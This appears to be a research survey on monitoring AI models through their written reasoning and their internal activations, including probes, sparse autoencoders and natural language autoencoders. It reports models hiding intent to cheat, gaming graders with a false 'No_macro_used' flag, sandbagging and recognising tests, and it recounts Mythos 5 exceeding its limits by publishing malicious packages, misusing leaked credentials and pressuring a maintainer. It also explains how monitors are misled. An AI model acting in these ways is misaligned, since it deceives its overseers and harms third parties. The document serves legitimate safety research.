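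Anthropic argues that text monitors can still be useful despite these omissions, because each pass through a model's layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps. To take more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. If a topic never appears in the written reasoning, the model can process it only within single passes, which limits how complex that reasoning can be.

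The argument fails if the text contains a hidden code. Anthropic tested for one by replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, which should have broken any code that depended on the exact wording. The model did just as well. OpenAI likewise found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning within unrelated text. One small exception to Anthropic's argument is that Mythos Preview probably gets some benefit from meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3", in place of reasoning, since each extra token gives it another pass. But those passes work almost entirely in parallel and cannot build on each other as ordinary reasoning does.

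Elaborate plans should therefore be hard to hide from a reader, at least for now. Simple faults are easier to hide, because a model needs few steps to recognise that it is being tested or to give a worse answer than it could. Anthropic has found that its models do not always mention when they recognise a test.

### Training changes what models write

If developers penalise a model for what it writes, it may learn to write something else. When Jiang and colleagues penalised a model for shortcuts that a text classifier detected in its code, the model learned to write different code. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found something similar for written reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without revealing its intention.

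Developers try to avoid this but don't always succeed. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how the models reason. It was confined to three areas, including office work and using graphical interfaces, but a habit learned there could spread to other areas.

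Earlier models are also an indirect source of pressure. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from their transcripts. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, and some of those had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview could pick up this style without being penalised itself.

A model's written reasoning can become harder to read even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. The June 2026 system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. A text monitor can fail on such reasoning even when nothing is missing from it.

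### How to measure monitorability

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can work out what a model did. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a set of tests for it. A model performs a task, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare that answer with the truth.

In an intervention test, the researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, they give the model a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that the researchers can measure directly, such as whether the model's code passes its tests without solving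 the task.

The score combines recall with the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = R × (1 − F)

where R is the recall and F the false positive rate. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, as does one that flags nothing, and random guessing can't average more than 0.25. Like the AUROC, the score ignores how rare bad cases are, so a monitor with a high score can still have low precision.

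The score also depends on the monitor's strength. For Astra, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, and a stronger or weaker one would give different results for the same transcripts. Some of the tests are also small. OpenAI reports an outcome-property test if it has at least three positive cases, and with three cases the recall can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. On one test, most of the difference between Astra and Sol came from two cases that the monitor missed.

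### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September, it reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to interpret and monitor than its predecessors'.

OpenAI compared monitors with three kinds of access. One read only the inputs and reasoning, another read only the inputs, actions and outputs, and the third read everything. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its reasoning at most lengths, and from the full transcript, but easier to monitor when the monitor couldn't read the reasoning.

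Astra scored lower than Sol mostly because it writes shorter reasoning, and more often writes little or none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap narrowed, and for long reasoning it largely closed on several tests. This comparison helps identify the cause, but an operator has to work with whatever length the model produces. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test.

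Wording accounted for some of the rest. On programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but such descriptions make the workarounds harder for a monitor to detect.

Astra's better scores from actions alone overstate how much more open it became. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI did not find that Astra had less intent to hide them. On two other tests, Astra scored better because the monitor made mistakes about Sol. Astra did become more open in two cases, where its final answers more often acknowledged information the researchers had added.

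OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, attributes the finding to tests with explicit instructions to evade monitoring. The system card is less reassuring because it reports a decline under ordinary conditions too. Models can sometimes evade both text monitors and activation monitors when instructed or trained to do so.

OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its reasoning when told to. The news site Forkast reports figures of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra, and connects the decline in legibility to a change in the model's architecture. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain the increase in control, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. The increase came during reinforcement learning and went along with the ability to solve problems without writing. OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

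Anthropic saw a similar but smaller change with Mythos Preview. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% to about 3.8%.

Astra respected security restrictions more reliably than Sol in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI released it partly for that reason. But evidence of good behavior is less convincing when the monitors for bad behavior have become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the written reasoning. According to the system card, OpenAI is investigating one such method, activation monitoring.

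### Text and activations on the same transcripts

Few studies directly compare activation monitors with text monitors, and each has a limitation. Alfano and colleagues' activation monitor caught more harmful cybersecurity passages than a text monitor did, but the evidence was in the text, so a better text monitor might have done as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe distinguished lies from honest denials that looked the same, but only after they had removed the written reasoning. Goodfire's test of reward hacking is the most relevant because its probes caught hacks that a monitor of the models' reasoning had missed, but Goodfire sells activation monitors. None of the three activation monitors used an SAE.

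A second monitor is more useful when its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose a text monitor has 80% recall, an activation monitor has 60%, and each has a 1% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, an operator who responds to either alarm will miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of bad cases. If the activation monitor catches only cases that the text monitor also catches, it adds false alarms without catching any more bad cases. The table assumes independent errors and one bad case in 1,000.

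| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor alone | 80% | 1% | 7% |
| Either monitor | 92% | 1.99% | 4% |
| Both monitors | 48% | 0.01% | 83% |

"Either" makes sense if a person or a slower monitor checks the alarms, and "both" if an alarm cuts somebody off.

There is some reason to expect probes and text monitors to make different mistakes. The 2024 workshop paper mentioned earlier found that their errors were uncorrelated, though its text classifiers did not read a model's reasoning. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by the Deception Team at FAR.AI, describes two faults of text monitors. The team trained one model that judged other transcripts accurately but approved its own dangerous answers, which it recognised without being told they were its own. It trained another that persuaded a small monitor to accept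 code that only worked for the given test case. A linear probe should not share these faults, because it is not biased towards the model it monitors and cannot be persuaded by argument.

The team concedes that probes may generalise worse than language models. A language model can use its broad knowledge of the world to interpret an unfamiliar transcript, while a new probe has only its training examples to draw on. The benchmarks of SAE probes on shifted data give no reason to think SAEs remove this disadvantage.

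Activation monitors have a further weakness with long tasks. Suppose an agent weakens a program's security through three harmless-looking changes, hours apart. While it writes the second change, its activations need to contain only what helps it choose the next few tokens, not the whole plan, because it can look back at its earlier text. A monitor that scores each token separately might find nothing alarming, and taking the maximum or mean of the scores would not connect the three changes. A text monitor that reads the entire transcript at least has all three changes in its input.

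In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with long reasoning and with agents in complex environments. Henry gives this as one reason why nobody read the activations in the Hugging Face case.

Deliberate underperformance is a better target for activation monitors. When a model does badly on a safety evaluation, it is hard to tell from its actions whether it was unable to do better or chose not to. A deliberately bad answer may also take so little planning that the written reasoning shows no sign of it. A probe or an SAE feature that distinguished the two cases would provide information missing from both the answer and the reasoning.

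## Investigations of production models before release and after incidents

A developer can look for mismatches between a model's text and its activations before release, or after the model does something that needs explaining. Anthropic has published several such investigations, and the early ones used SAE features. By September 2026, it mainly used two other tools to explain incidents, one of which describes activations in ordinary English.

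### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's system card describes how researchers looked for signs of this recognition in the model's activations. They compared versions from early and late in the final stage of training and found SAE features that had become more active on alignment tests, including features for fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good results depended partly on recognising the tests.

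Another possible explanation is that a feature for suspicious content helps a model detect shady requests, whether or not the model treats them as tests. Suppressing the feature would then make the model less careful in general.

Researchers can also suppress evaluation awareness without an SAE. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested and subtracted the activations from a matching control prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the resulting vectors to raise and lower the model's awareness of being tested.

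### Translating an activation into text

To read an activation through an SAE, an investigator has to look up the labels of perhaps hundreds of active features and work out what they mean together. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a short description of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for three Claude models, including Opus 4.6.

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe an activation, with the activation replacing one token's vector in that prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only these passages and has to produce the original activation. It has the same layers as the model under study, up to the one the activation came from, followed by a linear map.

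The two models train together to reduce the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because it affects the error only through the words it happens to write. In the NLAs for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

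This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could do just as well with a private code, and in some early experiments the descriptions turned to gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both models on summaries that another Claude model wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting behavior. They checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

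Reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance. Training on summaries alone gave 30–40%, and the finished NLAs reached 60–80%, roughly the same as the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs.

### A false flag in Claude Mythos Preview

Before it released Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an NLA on a training transcript in which the instructions forbade macros. The model used a macro anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". It wrote nothing about why. The NLA's descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead that grader.

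The false statement is in the code, so a text monitor could have caught it by comparing the script with the instructions. The NLA adds a motive, without which the variable might look like carelessness or a routine declaration that the model added without checking.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support the NLA's account with an experiment on a different model and a much simpler task. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the NLA's descriptions.

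The researchers then edited those descriptions, changing "reward" to "penalty". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at a single token. Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. The descriptions had therefore captured something that influenced the answer.

Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an NLA can detect unspoken thoughts about a grader, but only indirect evidence that Mythos Preview had such thoughts when it wrote the variable.

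### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and nothing in its reasoning indicated that the situation might be a test. But the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

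To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description of the activation at each one. They counted a response as showing awareness if a second model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the evaluated model never mentioned a test in its text.

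For comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the same measure to transcripts of real use. It flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a score just above 5% would be hard to distinguish from noise.

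The researchers could not check the model's beliefs directly, so they tested whether their measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. This is limited evidence that the measure tracks the model's beliefs, because steering adds a "being tested" direction to the same activations that the NLA then describes. The NLA might report the added direction whether or not the model's beliefs had changed.

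The other experiment avoids this problem. Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone trying to understand a lab result. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Even then, the apparent awareness might come from the verbalizer. It starts as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can recognize benchmarks, and some of its descriptions name specific ones. If an activation represented only a multiple-choice chemistry question, the verbalizer could add that such questions usually come from tests. Making the prompt more realistic would remove that clue too, so measured awareness would fall whether it came from the original model or the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could infer more than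 the activation contains, but they expect this to be harder from a single activation than from a whole transcript. They mention linear probes as another possible way to detect unspoken awareness. A probe would be a useful check because it cannot draw on general knowledge about benchmarks.

The measure can also miss awareness that is plain from the text. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 mentioned its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, partly because the measure samples only 50 tokens from each response. If a remark about being tested takes up 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 has only about a 28% chance of including any of it. But the descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks also showed no awareness, and the researchers don't know why.

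These rates are therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how strongly Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The experiments also do not establish whether it would have behaved worse without that suspicion.

### Faults with a cause somebody could find

NLA evidence is much more convincing when the developer can check it against something outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, which suggested that the word had not triggered the switch. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

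The researchers studied five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions named that language well before the model used it, and rarely named any other foreign language. The model seemed to represent the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

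In another investigation, researchers used SAE features to check their findings. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, which looks like misreporting its evidence. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

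To test this account, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. This confirms where the answer came from, but not whether the model's failure to mention the tool was deceptive.

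### Natural language autoencoders compared with SAEs

An NLA can express ideas for which an SAE has no feature. An SAE might have features for Russian and for non-native speakers, but an auditor would have to guess that the model had combined them into a theory about this user. The NLA's descriptions state the theory. An NLA might also detect information that an activation stores nonlinearly, which linear methods can miss. But a model may be unable to put some of its own information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger trained into a model, which mechanistic methods might detect even if the verbalizer could not describe it.

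The flexibility of NLAs also allows them to invent details. They make false claims about the text they are describing at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

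Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this because they could compare the NLA's claims about the input with the input itself. They have no such test for claims about what the model intended, which matter most to safety investigators. SAE labels can also be wrong. Some deception features, for example, were inactive while the model lied. But an SAE feature keeps the same definition across transcripts, so researchers can test its label on thousands of passages, whereas an NLA writes a new description each time. The team found that SAE features generally supported the NLA's claims but were often too broad to confirm the details.

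Running an NLA also takes far more computation than running an SAE. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, an NLA would need at least 500 times the model's own computation for each token, or roughly 7,000 times as much as a full SAE encoder. A developer could plausibly run an SAE or a linear probe on every token during training, but could run an NLA on only a few selected passages.

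Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone used 16 high-end GPUs for a day and a half.

### The auditing benchmark

The NLA was worth the extra resources in audits of Anthropic's hidden-objective model, because it helped agents while a generic SAE did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of this behavior as a known reward-model bias.

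Both tools were trained on generic text, but the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the fictional Oxford study. The verbalizer's mentions of the study might therefore have come from its own weights rather than from the activations. However, a second NLA, which took activations from a later layer, often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If the knowledge had come only from the verbalizer's weights, the choice of layer should have mattered less. Earlier work with SAEs had also found no reward-model feature at the later layers.

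This sensitivity to layer is a practical problem for an auditor, who would not normally know which layer to examine. The researchers chose the successful layer because the earlier SAE work had found the relevant feature there.

The NLA helped agents connect the odd behaviors to a common cause, but agents that had it did not find significantly more of those behaviors. When agents could search only the first-stage training data, the NLA gave them no benefit.

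### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

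Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

To compare those statements with the activations, Anthropic mainly used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, neither of which is an SAE. The T-lens averages the activations just before a given word across a large collection of text, then measures how closely a new activation resembles that average. An activation that resembles those before "perhaps" may represent uncertainty, even if the model writes something confident. The T-lens can score only single words.

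| Model | What Anthropic looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | T-lens signs of uncertainty in sentences that called the environment simulated | 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5 | NLA descriptions calling the environment real while the model called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions |
| Mythos 5 | NLA signs of rationalization in answers that called its actions harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers |
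| Internal research model | NLA signs of rationalization after it said it would not attack a real target, then carried on | 10 of 210 answers |

Anthropic seems right to treat these results as inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. The assessment gives no rate for exercises that really were simulated to compare with the most striking figure, 44 in 234. "Real" is also ambiguous. One description called a cryptocurrency wallet real and funded, which might mean only that it worked, and a player could say the same of a wallet inside a game.

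Anthropic points out a similar weakness in the rationalization results. When a model writes an argument that its environment is simulated, the description "building a justification for continuing" may just summarize what the model wrote.

The other model in the table is an unreleased research model that broke into a third party's system. Anthropic looked for the same signs in answers where this model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and found none. But the model stopped in only 15 answers to the question in the table. Even if it had rationalized at the same rate in those as in the other 210, there would have been about a 48% chance of seeing no cases. In the research model's original transcript, the NLA showed consistent signs of rationalization at only one point, after the model had established that its internet connection was real. Anthropic found no evidence there that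 the model was hiding a belief that its environment was real.

### What behavioral tests added

Anthropic learned more from behavioral tests. It showed each tool output from the incident, without the surrounding transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated incoming evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system but failed to do so during the task.

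Anthropic also reran the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. The model stopped pursuing its original route to the upload only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet.

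These experiments provide some evidence that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation did not control its actions, but they don't establish that it secretly believed the opposite. Mythos 5 often attacked after writing down the thought "this is real", so an activation monitor that detected this thought might have predicted its attacks poorly.

Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards. The reasoning referred to a simulation, so the monitor judged the model's actions harmless and flagged only about 1% of them. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning from a monitor takes less work than reading activations, but the monitor then misses any honest admissions in the reasoning.

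Claude Opus 4.7's behavior needed less interpretation. The model attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the site was real but assumed that the exercise included it. A notice that access was forbidden greatly reduced its attacks, and a more forceful instruction stopped them.

### The UK AI Security Institute case

Mythos 5 also attacked real targets during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

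AISI's own researchers studied the model's behavior, reasoning and answers to questions in simulated versions of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

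In those situations, the model revealed the relevant knowledge when asked directly, without any access to its activations, but it attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation. Evaluators who do this can judge the model's conduct without first determining what it believed.

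### Who can check these findings

Interpretability investigations have so far played a small part in Anthropic's decisions about whether a model is safe. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven kinds of evidence that Opus 4.6 could not undermine its own alignment assessment. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says such work on recent models gives it further reassurance, though only a "limited amount" has been done.

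Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how its models would behave in the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had never tested them on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its limits. An SAE or an NLA could not have filled this gap without a transcript of such an exercise.

The published episodes are also a selected sample. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, but applied its full set of methods to only three incidents. The Mythos Preview case is a single transcript, and the NLA examples accompanying these cases are curated excerpts. An NLA generates different text each time it describes the same activation, which gives a researcher many chances to find a striking sentence. To guard against this in the incident assessment, Anthropic counted a sign of rationalization only if it covered at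 least ten tokens in at least three of five attempts. It is still unclear how often that rule would produce false positives.

Even a representative sample would not settle the main question, because nobody has ground truth for what Mythos 5 believed about the internet. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and about what the evidence implied.

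Anthropic also has an interest in the answer because it sells the models. But it withdrew the more reassuring account it gave in July and hired METR to investigate the four incidents independently. Its description of the agreement mentions transcripts and interviews with employees, but not activations. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript and NLAs for several open models. Outsiders can therefore repeat the text analysis and test the method on those models, but they cannot check the readings of Mythos 5's activations.

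## Monitors running in deployed systems

A deployed activation monitor has to process all of a company's traffic, most of it harmless. Several companies have described such monitors, and most use probes on raw activations. The main exception is Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that runs an SAE on the messages people send to its AI agents.

### Rakuten's detector of personal data

Rakuten's monitor scans messages for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese, so the company can remove them before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) explains that the monitor had to be cheap enough to run on every message and miss as little personal data as possible. Rakuten did not want to train it on customers' personal data, so a language model wrote the training examples.

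The monitor passes each message through a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Goodfire calls a sidecar, instead of using the activations of the model that answers the customer. An SAE with 32,768 features, which Goodfire trained on English and Japanese text, then encodes Llama's activations from the end of layer 12. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, assigns each token to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none. The SAE encoder performs about 134 million multiplications per token, less than 2% of the number Llama performs.

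Using a second model limits what the monitor can detect. If the agent decides to send a customer's address to the wrong company, the sidecar could represent the address, but the decision exists only in the agent's activations. Rakuten's monitor therefore looks only for content that a careful reader could find in the text.

Goodfire tested the monitor on synthetic messages like the training examples, on a mixture that included synthetic messages made to resemble Rakuten's traffic, and on real traffic. The real messages varied more in format and length. SAE probes performed considerably better on them than ordinary probes on raw activations, and beat attention probes by a smaller margin.

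A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, did as well as the SAE probes on exact matches, where the monitor has to mark precisely the tokens that make up, for example, an address. It did better than them on partial matches, where marking half the tokens is enough. Neither measure quite fits the purpose. A monitor can pass the partial test while leaving half an address unmarked, which may still identify somebody, and it can fail the exact test by marking one token too many, which exposes nothing.

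### Why the SAE probes did better

These results surprised Goodfire, because in most earlier benchmarks SAE probes had handled distribution shift worse. Goodfire suggests several explanations. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies, and the task was to classify individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Goodfire's SAE also had only eight features for each activation entry, compared with 32 in most earlier work. A smaller dictionary should split each concept into fewer features, which might help a classifier trained on few examples.

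The last explanation is that much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On data like the training set, SAE probes beat raw probes in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone. This fits the explanation, although Goodfire used different SAEs for the three comparisons and a different version of Llama for the Japanese one.

The choice of classifier may also have hurt performance on raw activations. Goodfire used XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees whose branches each test one input at a time. That suits SAE features better than raw activations, whose individual entries need not mean anything. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and chose XGBoost because it performed best, but if that comparison used synthetic data, XGBoost could still have been a poor choice for real traffic. The classifier can't be the whole explanation,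 though, because the attention probe on raw activations also performed worse, and it did not have this limitation.

### How much of the saving came from the SAE?

When Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, the model's F1 score was 51%. The SAE probe scored 96% using the same model. Llama's activations evidently contained information that prompting did not elicit, but the probe was also trained for the task, while the prompted model was not. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning can also succeed on this task.

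Larger models did the task well with only a prompt. Goodfire says its probe costs about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1 for comparable performance. The saving comes from using a small model, and would be about the same with a probe on raw activations. DeBERTa is even smaller than the model Goodfire's probe runs on.

Goodfire's better argument for the sidecar is that it is easier to extend. If Rakuten also wanted to detect bank account numbers, it would have to train DeBERTa further without damaging its existing abilities, or run a second fine-tuned model. With a sidecar, it can add another classifier and leave the existing ones unchanged. Probes on raw activations have the same advantage, but an SAE also lets Rakuten check which features the classifier relies on. Goodfire says it found these features very interpretable in its initial investigations,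 but it did not report the results.

Rakuten's monitor is good evidence that companies can run SAEs in production, but weaker evidence that they should choose them for this task, given how well DeBERTa did.

### Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks

Anthropic uses a linear probe in a system that stops Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Anthropic tested SAE features on bioweapons prompts in 2024, but the 2026 paper does not compare them with the probe.

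The probe combines activations from every layer and produces a score at each token while Claude is writing. Its training labels, however, apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same chemistry question, and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a large penalty.

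They also average the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd token does not set off an alarm. In use, they replace this with a running average:

s_t = αz_t + (1 − α)s_{t−1}

where z is the probe's score at each token, s is the smoothed score and α sets the weight of the newest token. If α is 0.5, s starts at zero, and the probe gives scores of −2, −2, 4 and 4, the smoothed scores are −1, −1.5, 1.25 and 2.63. With a threshold of 2, one high score would not raise an alarm, but two in a row would. The system only has to remember one number between tokens.

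An alarm from the probe does not block the answer. It sends the exchange to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would give −0.25, so the second classifier can overrule a moderately confident probe.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second, larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe would flag far too much traffic to decide refusals by itself, but using it first means the larger classifier doesn't have to check about 94% of traffic.

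Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs. They paid people to attack each one and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
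| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large and clear, but the improvement in security is uncertain because the last row depends on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. If the true rate were the one in the row above, attackers would still have found at most one vulnerability in that many attempts about 48% of the time. The version with the probe also refused slightly more production queries than the version without it.

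Combining a probe with a Haiku classifier helped on a fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than another language model's scores did, so the probe and the classifier corrected more of each other's mistakes. But the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Long prompts to Gemini

Google DeepMind also chose probes on raw activations for its defence against cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash that informed the probes Google deployed. These probes monitor only the user's input. Several of the researchers had previously worked on the SAE benchmarks that gave negative results.

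The main problem was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where a harmful request may be a tiny part of the text. Attention probes take a weighted average across tokens, so thousands of harmless tokens can dilute the signal from a few harmful ones. They also raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried taking the highest value across all tokens instead. Another of their designs averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

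The new designs let the team train on short prompts and still detect attacks in long ones. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

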